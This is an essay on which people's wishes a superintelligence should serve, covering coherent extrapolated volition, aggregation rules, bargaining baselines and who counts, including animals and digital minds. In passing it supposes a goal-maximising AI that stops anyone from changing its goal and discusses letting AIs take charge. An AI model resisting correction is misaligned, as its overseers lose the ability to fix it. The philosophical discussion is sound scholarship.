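# Whose values a superintelligence should serve, and how much say each person could have

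## The question and the concepts it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or organisation at nearly every task that matters. Much of the research on making such systems safe is about how to get one to pursue the goal its builders intended. Even if the builders succeed, there is still the question of whose wishes that goal should reflect. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have approached this question in different ways, and many of their proposals start from what individual people want rather than from a single theory of what is good.

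Suppose an AI system can carry out almost any plan, and three people disagree about what it should do. Ines wants people to stay on Earth and leave every other planet and star untouched. Marek wants to settle all of them, with as many people as they can hold. Ruth wants everybody, wherever they live, to keep the law of her religion. None of the three is stupid or cruel, but no future satisfies them all. With ordinary technology, such people obstruct one another, and each gets part of what they want. The system removes most of those obstacles, so the person whose wish it acts on could get nearly everything and the other two could get nothing, possibly permanently.

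### Three kinds of answer

Under one policy, obedience, the system does what its operator tells it to do. *Intent alignment without moral alignment*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "intent alignment" for getting an AI to try to do what its operator intends, and "moral alignment" for working out what the operator ought to intend. Obedience is attractive mainly because it needs only intent alignment. Nobody has to finish moral philosophy first, and an operator who sees a plan going wrong can call it off. But if Marek is the operator, Ines and Ruth get only what he chooses to leave them, and everyone who foresees this has a reason to take control before he does. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the paper that began much of this debate, held that the programmers of such a system are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

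Someone could instead pick the moral theory they believe is correct and have the system follow it, even if others object. If moral questions have right answers, polling people is an odd way to find them, and majorities have been badly wrong before. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking well. This suggests having the system work out what is right instead of giving it a theory. Bostrom later named this option "moral rightness", and Haggstrom (2014) discussed it in posts on Bostrom's book.

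Yudkowsky objects to writing the theory down because it may be wrong, and a system that maximises a fixed goal would stop anyone from changing the goal later. Even if everything in the theory is right, it will leave things out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a list of ten principles would cover at most ten of them. His example of the result is an AI that keeps people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Telling the system to find the right theory for itself has a different problem. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, explains that a machine needs a question it can compute, and "right" is only a word. Anyone who is sure that "right" doesn't mean maximising paperclips must already know something about the question, and the programmers would have to get that knowledge into the machine.

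The remaining policy gives weight to each person's volition, meaning what she wants, including on reflection, and not only what she asks for. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants his request but goes against his volition. The case for weighing everyone's volition is that Ines, Marek and Ruth all have to live with the result, and none of them has to prove a moral theory to the others before getting a say. The case against is that people want incompatible things, so somebody must choose how to combine their wishes, and that seems to be the operator again. Yudkowsky conceded much of this, writing that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision and that the programmers' choices will make huge differences whether they like it or not.

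Yudkowsky did have a test for whether a choice of rule is a power grab. In his example, Dennis thinks fairness means that Dennis owns the world. Dennis may advise the programmer, but the programmer deletes Dennis's name from the advice before reading it, and the test is what general policy Dennis would then recommend. Marek fails if he says "do what Marek wants", but Ruth seems to pass, because she can recommend her religion's law without mentioning herself. Yudkowsky's reply was a longer thought experiment, in which religious extremists are writing the AI and ask what advice they would give to an unbeliever doing the same job. "Follow our scripture" is useless advice, since the unbeliever would never take it. They end up telling him to consult everyone in the world, as a wiser version of each person would judge, and then they have to ask why the same advice doesn't apply to them. This is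 a good argument for people who fear that they may be mistaken, but it won't persuade someone without that fear, which is why Yudkowsky made his extremists unusually cautious.

He also thought that weighing volitions makes a separate moral theory unnecessary. If some chain of moral reasoning is so compelling that any open-minded person would accept it, then people's considered wishes will already reflect it. That holds only if people would in fact be moved by it. KatjaGrace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked whether an objective morality would be relevant if we did not care about it. She also asked when a laboratory should choose morality over humanity's considered wishes, and one participant answered that it should do so if those wishes turned out to include unacceptable amounts of suffering. So anyone who thinks people might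 still want something terrible after unlimited reflection will expect the two policies to give different results. But it is hard to see how such a person would find the correct moral theory without relying on somebody's considered judgement, probably their own.

### Open-ended mandates and instructions

The system described so far receives an open-ended goal once and then pursues it without consulting anyone. A system that only follows instructions does a bounded job and waits for the next one. Arbital calls this kind "Task AGI" and recommends building it first, because an autonomous system with an unlimited mission is harder to make safe. Under that plan, humanity's considered wishes would be the target for a second system, and people can agree on that target in advance.

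Building the limited machine first postpones the question of whose wishes count, but the question returns in another form because somebody has to give the instructions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses the example of a couple who buy a household robot together. Even if the robot follows orders perfectly, it needs a way to compromise when their orders conflict. Two nations that deploy a powerful system together have the same problem on a larger scale.

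The distinction became a subject of public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives were objecting to the idea that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems, a view supposedly common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding this view. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes much of his reply, in which he wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", and that efficiency never justifies giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, pointed out that Amodei distinguished machines that govern people from machines that do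 more of people's work.

If humans keep giving the instructions, the next question is which humans. In a CBS interview that September, Amodei said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He leaned towards joint oversight by several elected governments, which he expected to take years to set up. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critic's newsletter essay that quotes the interview, objects that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology at all, and that nobody voted for it. Days later, the heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that their post leaves it to society to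 decide how far such systems should exceed human intelligence. But "society" and "humanity" can give instructions only through particular people, and Ines, Marek and Ruth, who belong to both, would give different ones.

Some observers doubt that the instruction-following arrangement would last. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Being Against Handoverism* that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of to letting AIs take charge is either worse or too unstable to survive. If he is right, people who build superintelligence will eventually need an answer for the open-ended case.

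### Four terms and a worked example

With Ruth left aside for now, Ines and Marek have three possible outcomes. In the first, they fail to agree, each builds a separate machine, and the machines compete. In the second, they split the stars, settling half and leaving half untouched. In the third, they settle all the stars.

| Outcome | Ines | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Rival machines | 2 | 2 |
| Split the stars | 6 | 5 |
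| Settle everything | 0 | 10 |

Each column is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly someone prefers it. The numbers summarise the person's choices and don't measure a quantity in the person's head. Yudkowsky explained in a mailing-list post of June 2004 that, in the original mathematics, any set of decisions that obeys certain consistency rules can be summarised this way, so that "wanting is deduced from deciding". For example, Marek's 5 for the split means that he values it exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/8 chance of settling everything and a 5/8 chance of rival machines, since 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 2 = 5.

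A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by their own judgment. Moving from rival machines to the split is a Pareto improvement, because Ines goes from 2 to 6 and Marek from 2 to 5. Moving from rival machines to settling everything isn't, because Ines drops to 0. Ines and Marek disagree about whether the split or settling everything is better, and moving between those two isn't a Pareto improvement in either direction.

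To get further, they need an aggregation rule, any procedure that turns many people's wishes into one decision or policy. Adding the numbers gives 4, 11 and 10, so the split wins narrowly. Choosing the outcome whose worst-off person does best also selects the split. Arbital describes an everyday rule for bringing juice to two thirsty people in one trip to the fridge. The person fetching it brings a juice that both like if there is one. Otherwise, they flip a coin or use some similar method to decide whose preference wins, and bring a juice that this person likes and the other doesn't much mind.

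The narrow win under addition depends on the unit used for each person's numbers. If we double all of Marek's numbers, to 4, 10 and 20, he would still make every choice he made before, including the gamble, since 3/8 × 20 + 5/8 × 4 = 10. But the totals become 6, 16 and 20, and settling everything wins. Marek's choices determine the proportions between his own numbers, not the size of the unit. The same is true of Ines, so the table doesn't show how many of her points equal one of his. We could set a rate, for instance by scaling everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, but that adds a doubtful assumption. It treats a person who barely cares about the result as though she cared as much as a person whose life depends on it.

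Weights don't solve the problem. The economist John Harsanyi recommended maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, and Critch's paper includes a proof that a policy is Pareto optimal (nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for the other) exactly when it maximises such a sum for some choice of weights. The proof assumes that the machine may randomise between policies and that the sum uses each party's own expectations. With weights that add up to 1 and the numbers in the table, the split scores higher than settling everything whenever Ines's weight is above 5/11. The proof doesn't establish whether she should have that much. Doubling Marek's numbers has the same effect as doubling his weight relative to hers, so an argument about units is also an argument about influence. Critch also found that fixed weights on the two utilities are no longer enough once the parties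 hold different beliefs about the world. Each party expects the machine's observations to support its own beliefs, so each expects to do better under a policy that, much like a bet, shifts priority over time towards whichever party predicted those observations better.

The last term is the baseline, or disagreement point, which is what happens if a negotiation fails. Here, Ines and Marek would build rival machines, an outcome worth 2 to each of them, so Ines would reject any deal that gave her less than 2. Now suppose Marek is far ahead in building his machine, so that rivalry would end at 0 for Ines and 8 for Marek. The split is worth only 5 to him, so he turns it down. Settling everything raises him to 10 and leaves Ines at 0, which makes it a Pareto improvement on the new baseline. Their preferences haven't changed, but Ines has lost half the stars because her prospects without a deal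 got worse. Economists have devised rules, known as bargaining solutions, for choosing among the deals that beat a given baseline, but a fair-looking rule can't make up for a lopsided baseline.

### How the debate developed

In a 2004 paper published at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which a superintelligence does what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. He warned readers that the subject was easy, fun and distracting compared with the engineering. Within two days he declared the text obsolete, because he had confused a procedure for starting the process with a description of a nice place to live. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) recast the idea for the academic field of machine ethics as an alternative to programming in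 any particular moral theory. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated CEV as a major option and considered moral rightness alongside it. Some later work, including Critch's, drew on two older fields: social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of making group decisions, and bargaining theory, which goes back to a 1950 paper by John Nash and, unlike CEV, starts from the assumption that people want different things.

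Opinions in late 2026 on how near such systems are range from "already here" to "nowhere close". An Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described as unverified. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk then declared that superintelligence had arrived, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that cars still can't fully drive themselves and no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. That same month, Mowshowitz (2026) collected several shortened forecasts in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030, and gave a section to the many sceptics.

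## What a person's volition is, and where volitions agree

Giving weight to everyone's volition requires some way of working out what one person's volition is. Arbital begins with the example of a friend who asks for orange juice. Someone goes to the fridge for her, finds only lemonade, and brings that, guessing that she would want it if she knew what was in the fridge. This is already extrapolation, because the helper used a mental model of the friend to predict what she would want with better information, and then acted on that prediction.

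### Extrapolating one person

Yudkowsky's version changes three things about the person. She knows more facts, she has considered more arguments, and she understands and controls herself better.

Giving a person more facts is the easiest change to picture. A comment under a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 describes how a machine might do this. The machine watches the person and builds a model that predicts her choices. If she mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that she will drink it. The machine then separates her values from her beliefs, replaces her beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that she will leave the bleach alone. The comment acknowledges that an accurate model of a real person would be messy, and separating values from beliefs is most of the difficulty.

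Arbital gives an example of how hearing more arguments could change what a person wants. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time, even though no fact about the Capulets had changed. Its example for self-knowledge is a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes and thinks his motives are kind. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and drop the campaign.

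Self-control is harder. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. In fact, Fred hates Steve and invented the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Most readers will side with the part of Fred that opposes murder, but suppose Ruth doubts her religion and wishes she didn't. Making her more the person she wishes to be would remove the doubts, while making her better informed might strengthen them. Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which other parts.

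Yudkowsky used three terms to describe how far an extrapolation can be trusted. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best available forecast gives a person a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person will refuse a banana if they get one and complain if they don't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. If the distance is short, they agree as soon as they hear the explanation. If it is medium, they need a long education first, and if it is long, they find the wish incomprehensible.

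He thought that people helping a friend should extrapolate the friend's volition only a short distance, because humans extrapolate badly and enjoy running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. He also thought a superintelligence could extrapolate further, but he would want a comprehensible reason before handing the world to a volition that nobody could comprehend.

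### Objections to idealised advisers

Philosophers were idealising people's desires long before anyone proposed that a machine do it. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. This simple version has a flaw, which crazy88's post illustrates with someone who wants to see a film. He should look up the session times, but a fully informed version of him already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Later philosophers, including Peter Railton, therefore asked what the informed version would want the ordinary one to do. Theories of this kind are called ideal advisor theories. David Sobel published four objections to them in 1994, which the post applies to CEV.

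One problem is that Ruth could have several idealised advisers. Her outlook at thirty differs from her outlook at sixty, so idealised versions of her built from each would give different advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them means deciding how much each counts.

Two more depend on the claim that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's judgement of another. According to Sobel, the best way round this is amnesia, where the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But an adviser who remembers a thousand lives at once no longer sees any of them as he did while living it, and the experience might drive him mad. Requiring him to stay sane may not help, since a mind that could do so may be too unlike the original person to speak for her. One can reject the starting claim,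 though. People addicted to heroin know better than anyone how it feels to want it, and few of us would take that as a reason to follow their advice about it.

The post replaces the single adviser with many versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths. A machine simulates them and has them vote and trade with one another. This combines their views without requiring any version to live several lives and forget them. But no version has lived every life, so some will misjudge the lives they haven't lived, and if most paths lead to insanity, a random selection produces a parliament of the insane. The machine also has to compare how strongly different versions wish for things, which is the same problem as comparing Ines's and Marek's units. And a sufficiently detailed simulation may itself be a person. Yudkowsky wanted predictions that don't create people,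 but he worried that this restriction could bias the results, for instance on which simulations are sentient.

Sobel's remaining objection is that the adviser, having known something close to perfection, might conclude that the ordinary person is better off dead. People sometimes see their own lives this way after an accident damages their mind, comparing what they have with what they lost. The post concedes that many advisers may be no better than one in this respect. A comment under Arbital's article proposes limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see her as misinformed instead of hopeless. An adviser could also recommend improving her, since whoever made the idealised version evidently knows how.

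The advice to die can be avoided, but an adviser that merely looks down on her is harder to deal with. It might recommend replacing her friends, her faith and her work with things she doesn't want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will aim at a very good future, suggests that many people would find their idealised self undesirably alien and ignore its advice.

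One defence of CEV, in crazy88's post, is that it has a different purpose from philosophers' theories of a person's good. Those theories have to give the right answer in every case, while CEV only has to estimate people's values well enough to choose what sort of superintelligence to create. That excuses some odd results, but while a philosopher's mistaken definition harms nobody, a superintelligence acting on a mistaken estimate could do permanent damage.

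Preferences can also fail before anyone idealises them. Arbital describes a person who picks onions over pineapple on her pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Experimenters can produce circles like this by arranging three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. No utility function fits her choices, because onions would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushrooms, and mushrooms a higher one than onions. The article offers several ways to help her anyway:

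- let her pick from all three at once
- give her the one she would enjoy most
- leave the choice to her and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous
- work out what she would ask for after somebody explained the circle to her

If the last answer depends on how somebody words the explanation, the article uses one of the other answers instead. All of them are better than refusing to help, but they can lead to different pizzas.

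That hardly matters with pizza, but it does in an example from Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. A person considering marriage knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. She already has the relevant information, so more won't help her. Yudkowsky would call this "muddle", and his proposal gives muddled wishes less weight.

### Acting where volitions agree

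Once the system has extrapolated each person's volition, CEV has it look for where those volitions agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still differ about pizza toppings. The system should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let each person choose their own toppings. Ines, Marek and Ruth would presumably all want protection from a plague, so the system could provide it without taking a side in their disagreement about the stars.

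Yudkowsky treated coherence as a matter of degree. It rises as more people share a wish and as they hold it more strongly or for more settled reasons, and it falls as others disagree. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might therefore counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted it to be easier to block something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Where spread and muddle make people's wishes too chaotic to predict, the system should stop rather than guess.

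Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules in the same paper. He noticed that if every change needs broad agreement, people will also struggle to replace a bad rule the programmers put in at the start. He decided that the coherence rules belonged mainly to a world people might later choose, and should be part of the first system only if they didn't make that system too hard to change. So the paper doesn't specify how much agreement the first system would need before acting.

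People's volitions might also agree on almost nothing. Arbital answers that disagreement even about avoiding the paperclips would be suspicious, and would probably mean that the designers had chosen a silly definition of volition. This is reasonable for paperclips. But the article warns against trying a dozen definitions until one gives an acceptable answer, because the first one that does probably still has flaws, all of them hidden.

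A forum post titled *CEV* also argues that more extrapolation makes coherence harder, because people's ideas of who they would like to be are abstract and differ widely. One reader suggested reversing the order, first finding what humanity wants together and then extrapolating that. This keeps people close to the agreement they already have, but it also starts from their present mistakes. For example, if everyone wrongly believes that the diamond is in box A, they will agree to choose box A.

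### Agreeing on a method before knowing the result

CEV could also appeal to people who now disagree about values, and this attraction depends less on whether their volitions end up agreeing. Arbital gives the example of two honest physicists. Millikan believes that an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes that it weighs a million times less. Each would object to an AI with the other's number built in, and neither would accept a number in between. But both could accept an AI that evaluates evidence by probability theory, prefers simpler explanations, and works out the mass for itself. They agree on the question and how to answer it, and each expects to be proved right.

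People who disagree about morality might all accept CEV because each expects it to support their own view. Ruth thinks that anyone who knew enough would adopt her religion's law. Marek thinks that anyone who thought long enough would want to settle the stars. Both can accept it now, although at least one of them will be disappointed. Arbital acknowledges that this kind of agreement is easier while nobody knows what CEV would produce.

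One weakness of the comparison is that an electron has a mass whatever physicists think, whereas CEV has no hidden fact to uncover if Ruth and Marek would want different things after any amount of reflection. The article itself considers it unlikely that all humans are implicitly asking the same moral question. It argues instead that as long as nobody knows the results, Alice can give Carol little reason to use Alice's volition rather than Bob's, unless Alice's is more likely to agree with Carol's own. Everyone is in the same position, so they might as well include everyone. I think this argument works on people who need Carol's support, but it gives Marek no reason to sign if he is about to finish his machine without her.

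Doing what is morally right is a different target from CEV, though the two are close for any one person under the theory of ethics that Arbital pairs with CEV. On that theory, when Ines asks what is right, she is asking what she would want if her extrapolation were complete, with no missing facts or arguments and no weaknesses or blind spots in the way. The theory defines rightness separately for each speaker, so if Ines and Marek would still disagree under those conditions, they have different standards of rightness. Where those standards conflict, CEV need not follow either.

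If moral facts exist independently of what anyone wants, the difference is larger. Forethought expects that the correct morality would then strike most people as very weird, even alien. A system built to do what is right might do something everyone would hate, and CEV might do something wrong because everyone wanted it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a proposal he called moral permissibility, which combines morality with humanity's CEV. The system rules out morally forbidden options, follows humanity's CEV in choosing among the rest, and shuts itself down if moral terms turn out to have no clear meaning. This lets people keep something they care about even when giving it up would be morally better, as long as keeping it isn't wrong. But the designers still need to define "permissible" in a form a machine can compute, and a very strict morality would leave little for people's wishes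 to determine.

### Whether reflection brings people together

How much CEV could do depends on how far people would agree after reflection. There are reasons to hope for agreement. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and freedom. Over the last few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and towards democracy, and even most dictatorships now claim to be democratic.

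Forethought thinks that present agreement is weak evidence, because most of it concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only getting what you want will both favour curing a disease. Once the diseases are gone, the first may want to turn lives into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would see as a loss. People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought concludes that outward conformity often changes real beliefs eventually, so some of today's agreement may reflect who had power over whom.

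It also argues that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whatever their directions, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart. Technology may let people change even further. Some might stay roughly as they are, some might enhance their bodies, and others might copy their minds into computers and then rewrite them, each with AI advisers trained in a different way. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another forum post, suggests how much circumstances alone can change what people want. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt successfully and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, could end up empty.

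The walking comparison assumes that reflection has no common destination, which is what the two sides disagree about. Walkers heading for the same town get closer together as they go. So it matters why people disagree, and the optimists' best reply is that much moral disagreement comes from mistakes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Others reason badly from principles they share, and would see the error if someone pointed it out. A superintelligence could correct both kinds of mistake. Ruth's dispute with Ines and Marek looks like a disagreement about facts. She wants everyone to keep her religion's law because she believes that God gave it. If she is wrong, a better-informed Ruth may stop wanting this, and if she is right, Ines and Marek may start to want it.

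Forethought accepts that future people will probably make far fewer such errors, but denies that the rest of the disagreement will then disappear. Ines and Marek could agree on every fact about the stars, including how many people would live there and how happy they would be, and still disagree about whether to go. Forethought also argues more generally that if there are objective moral facts, people may learn them and not care, or may avoid learning something that would oblige them to change. If there are none, each person has to start from their own intuitions and reflect by their own rules, and people differ on how much weight a simple theory deserves against a strong intuition, and on how far they are willing to move from their present views. Even two people who arrived at classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most happiness minus suffering, would have to agree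 on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently.

Past moral progress gives little support to the hope, because people with modern values will see any trend towards those values as progress. The trend may owe more to who industrialised first or won which war, or to which values suited an industrial economy, which AI may end. Forethought also points out that many victims of past wrongs organised and protested, whereas the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't.

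Some people put their hopes in wealth rather than argument, because people who have everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on doing good. According to a Forethought essay, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. The essay treats this as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't make people much more generous, and adds that generous people could still disagree about what is good.

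I find the case against full convergence convincing, but CEV doesn't need full convergence. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to reach a near-best future, which it considers a narrow target, and whether they would be motivated to pursue it. Preventing extinction or curing diseases is a much wider target. CEV also doesn't need living people to act on what their reflective selves conclude, because the system would act for them, although people who reject those conclusions might reasonably object. So the argument weakens the hope that CEV would determine what a superintelligence should do with the stars much more than it weakens the case for using CEV to prevent disasters. Nobody has ever extrapolated a volition further than the short distances that friends manage, so there is no direct evidence either way.

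### What disagreement leaves unsettled

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, worked out what follows if idealised advisers still disagree. His advisers are rational, well informed and impartial, and each ranks the possible outcomes. He looks for a rule that turns their rankings into one, under four conditions:

- if every adviser prefers one outcome to another, it ranks higher
- if every adviser considers one outcome at least as good as another, the rule does too
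- every adviser counts equally
- the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the advisers rank those two

If there are more than two outcomes and the advisers could rank them in any way, exactly one rule satisfies all four. Adler calls it the Unanimity Rule. It leaves two outcomes unranked whenever one adviser prefers the first and another prefers the second.

If reflection leaves Ines's and Marek's rankings unchanged, this rule places splitting the stars above building rival machines. It doesn't rank splitting the stars against settling all of them. With billions of advisers, a single dissenter is enough to leave a pair unranked. Majority voting can satisfy the four conditions if the advisers' disagreements are limited in the right way, but Adler shows that two further requirements bring back the Unanimity Rule. One is that the same pattern of rankings must always produce the same result,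 whatever the outcomes are. A rule could rank more pairs if it used how strongly people care, but then it would need a common unit for comparing the strength of Ines's and Marek's preferences.

Adler quotes another solution that the philosopher Richard Brandt had considered. If fully rational people wouldn't all support the same moral code, "wrong" could mean whatever the speaker's own code would forbid if the speaker were fully rational. This gives Ines and Marek each an answer, but it doesn't settle what to do with the stars they share if their answers differ.

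Leaving contested matters alone works for pizza because each person can eat a different one. With the stars, somebody has to decide what leaving them alone means. It could mean keeping everyone on Earth, which gives Ines everything she wanted, or not interfering with anyone, which lets Marek launch his ships. Yudkowsky's advice was to keep options open where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable. This favours Ines for now, since settling the stars can be delayed but not easily undone. But Marek loses whatever his settlers would have done in the meantime, and if the two never agree, the temporary arrangement becomes permanent. Ruth has a similar problem, because letting each person choose which law to keep already rules out what she wants.

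## Who is counted, and with what weight

So far, Ines, Marek and Ruth have each counted as one person, and nobody else has counted. A real system would need a list of the beings whose volitions it takes as input, known as the extrapolation base, and a weight for each. The designers can't leave the list to the superintelligence, because it would first need to know whom to consult in drawing it up. Democracies have the same difficulty, which political theorists call the boundary problem. In the collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), Robert Goodin quotes another theorist's admission that an earlier, undemocratic decision about who belongs to a community partly determines the results of its votes, however well it conducts them.

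### The line around living humans

Yudkowsky would count every human now alive. People could agree on this simple rule without much negotiation, since it includes everyone who can currently argue about it. He also thinks it needn't harm those left out, because the people who are counted can want things on their behalf. If nearly everyone would want elephants to flourish after thinking about it, the system will look after elephants even though they aren't counted. Arbital adds that counting animals from the start could make a mistake permanent, whereas they can still be included later if people's extrapolated volitions favor it.

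People who have just gained influence don't always share it. Goodin recalls that before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* expected people who won the vote to help others win it too. Instead, the new middle-class voters wanted to conserve institutions they used to attack. This is only loose evidence about CEV, which would go by what people would want after far more thought, but it is a reason not to assume they would be generous.

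Yudkowsky's reasoning could also justify a much shorter list. The system's builders could consult only their own extrapolated volitions, on the grounds that these will want to consult everyone if that is a good idea. Arbital recognises this problem and gives a political reason for including everyone. People outside the project can support it, tolerate it, or get angry with a group that seems to be taking over the world. This argument includes people but not animals because only people can make trouble for the project.

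Small children and uncontacted peoples can't make trouble either, but Arbital counts them because ignoring powerless living people seems nastier than ignoring powerless dead ones, because they will live in the future the system shapes, and because their relatives might take offence. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replies that leaving out powerless animals is unfair in the same way. He suspects that people making this decision in the past would have left out many powerless humans without thinking it unfair. Babies also have hardly any opinions to extrapolate. The same baby might want one thing after growing up in Ruth's house and another after growing up in Marek's, so the designers would have to decide which upbringing the extrapolation assumes.

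The dead have a stronger claim than one might expect. Arbital concedes that some of them contributed to the project, naming the mathematician I. J. Good, and that their wishes would probably be less alien than those of any other group it leaves out. It leaves them out because the living can include them if they want to, and because the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't complain. Anyone who feels bound to carry out a dead friend's will can object that the dead may still have a claim. But the dead greatly outnumber the living, so they would dominate the result if everyone had equal weight. How much this matters depends on whether reflection makes people's values more alike. A medieval farmer who learned everything we know might side with Ines or still side with Ruth.

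People not yet born will have to live with the outcome, but the system's decisions affect which of them ever exist. Moret shows that this can go badly if the system tries to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acts, because it could create vast numbers of minds whose wishes are very easy to grant. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. A trillion such minds would already be fully satisfied, and their satisfaction could outweigh anything Ines or Marek wanted.

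Moret would instead count only the beings who exist at the time of each decision, and add new ones as they come into existence. Those already counted would know that any mind they create will be counted too, so he expects them to choose carefully which minds to create. But that depends on how they make decisions together. If 51% of them can get their way, they can create minds who agree with them until they are 99%. A rule that requires broad agreement would make this much harder.

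Gustaf Arrhenius, also writing in Bowman's collection, suggests that future people should have "guardian angels" who vote in their interests. He finds that some versions of the idea lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. This may be because an angel would presumably vote for its charge to exist and live well, and large happy populations have the most angels. The voting rule would then commit everyone to a particular moral theory, which many people hoped to avoid by consulting volitions.

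### Animals and digital minds

Moret proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. He would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He argues that it isn't enough for the people included to care about those left out, and imagines a system that extrapolates only the volition of the chief executive of the laboratory that built it, or only the volitions of men. After ideal reflection, the executive might give everyone else's interests the same weight as his own, but hardly anyone would accept the arrangement on that basis, because he might not.

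He thinks animals have even less reason to rely on humans. People tend to care most about those who resemble them, and they have treated animals terribly. If men had spent the last century keeping women in conditions like those of factory-farmed pigs, nobody would trust a system that consulted only men, however long it let them reflect.

Moret's main argument is about the scale of the possible harm. Settlers who like forests might take wild animals to thousands of planets, and many of those animals might have miserable lives. A superintelligence might run simulations of history detailed enough to contain suffering minds, or build subprograms that suffer as part of how they work. Non-humans are also easier to harm in huge numbers than humans. Software is easy to copy, wild animals keep reproducing on their own, and it is often hard to tell whether an animal or a program is suffering, whereas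 humans would resist or complain. Because the harm could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, Moret thinks that even a small chance of it should weigh heavily.

Yudkowsky's partial answer is that few people would gain much from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence, so a small group who strongly objected should be able to stop it. He also thinks it's fair that animal lovers would have to use some of their influence on this, because other people don't share their concern. This answer works best against cruelty for its own sake. Moret is more worried about suffering as a side effect of something people want very much, such as Marek's forests, and preventing that could use up most of the objectors' influence.

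Yudkowsky's other objection is that we might hate what animals turn out to want. In his example, animals outvote humans and choose a world in which they become god-emperors and rule over other, suffering animals. Moret replies that the victims would be counted too, and that the wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. This is a good answer to the worry about predators, but it is less convincing about strange wishes that use up the stars without hurting anyone, because no victims would vote against them.

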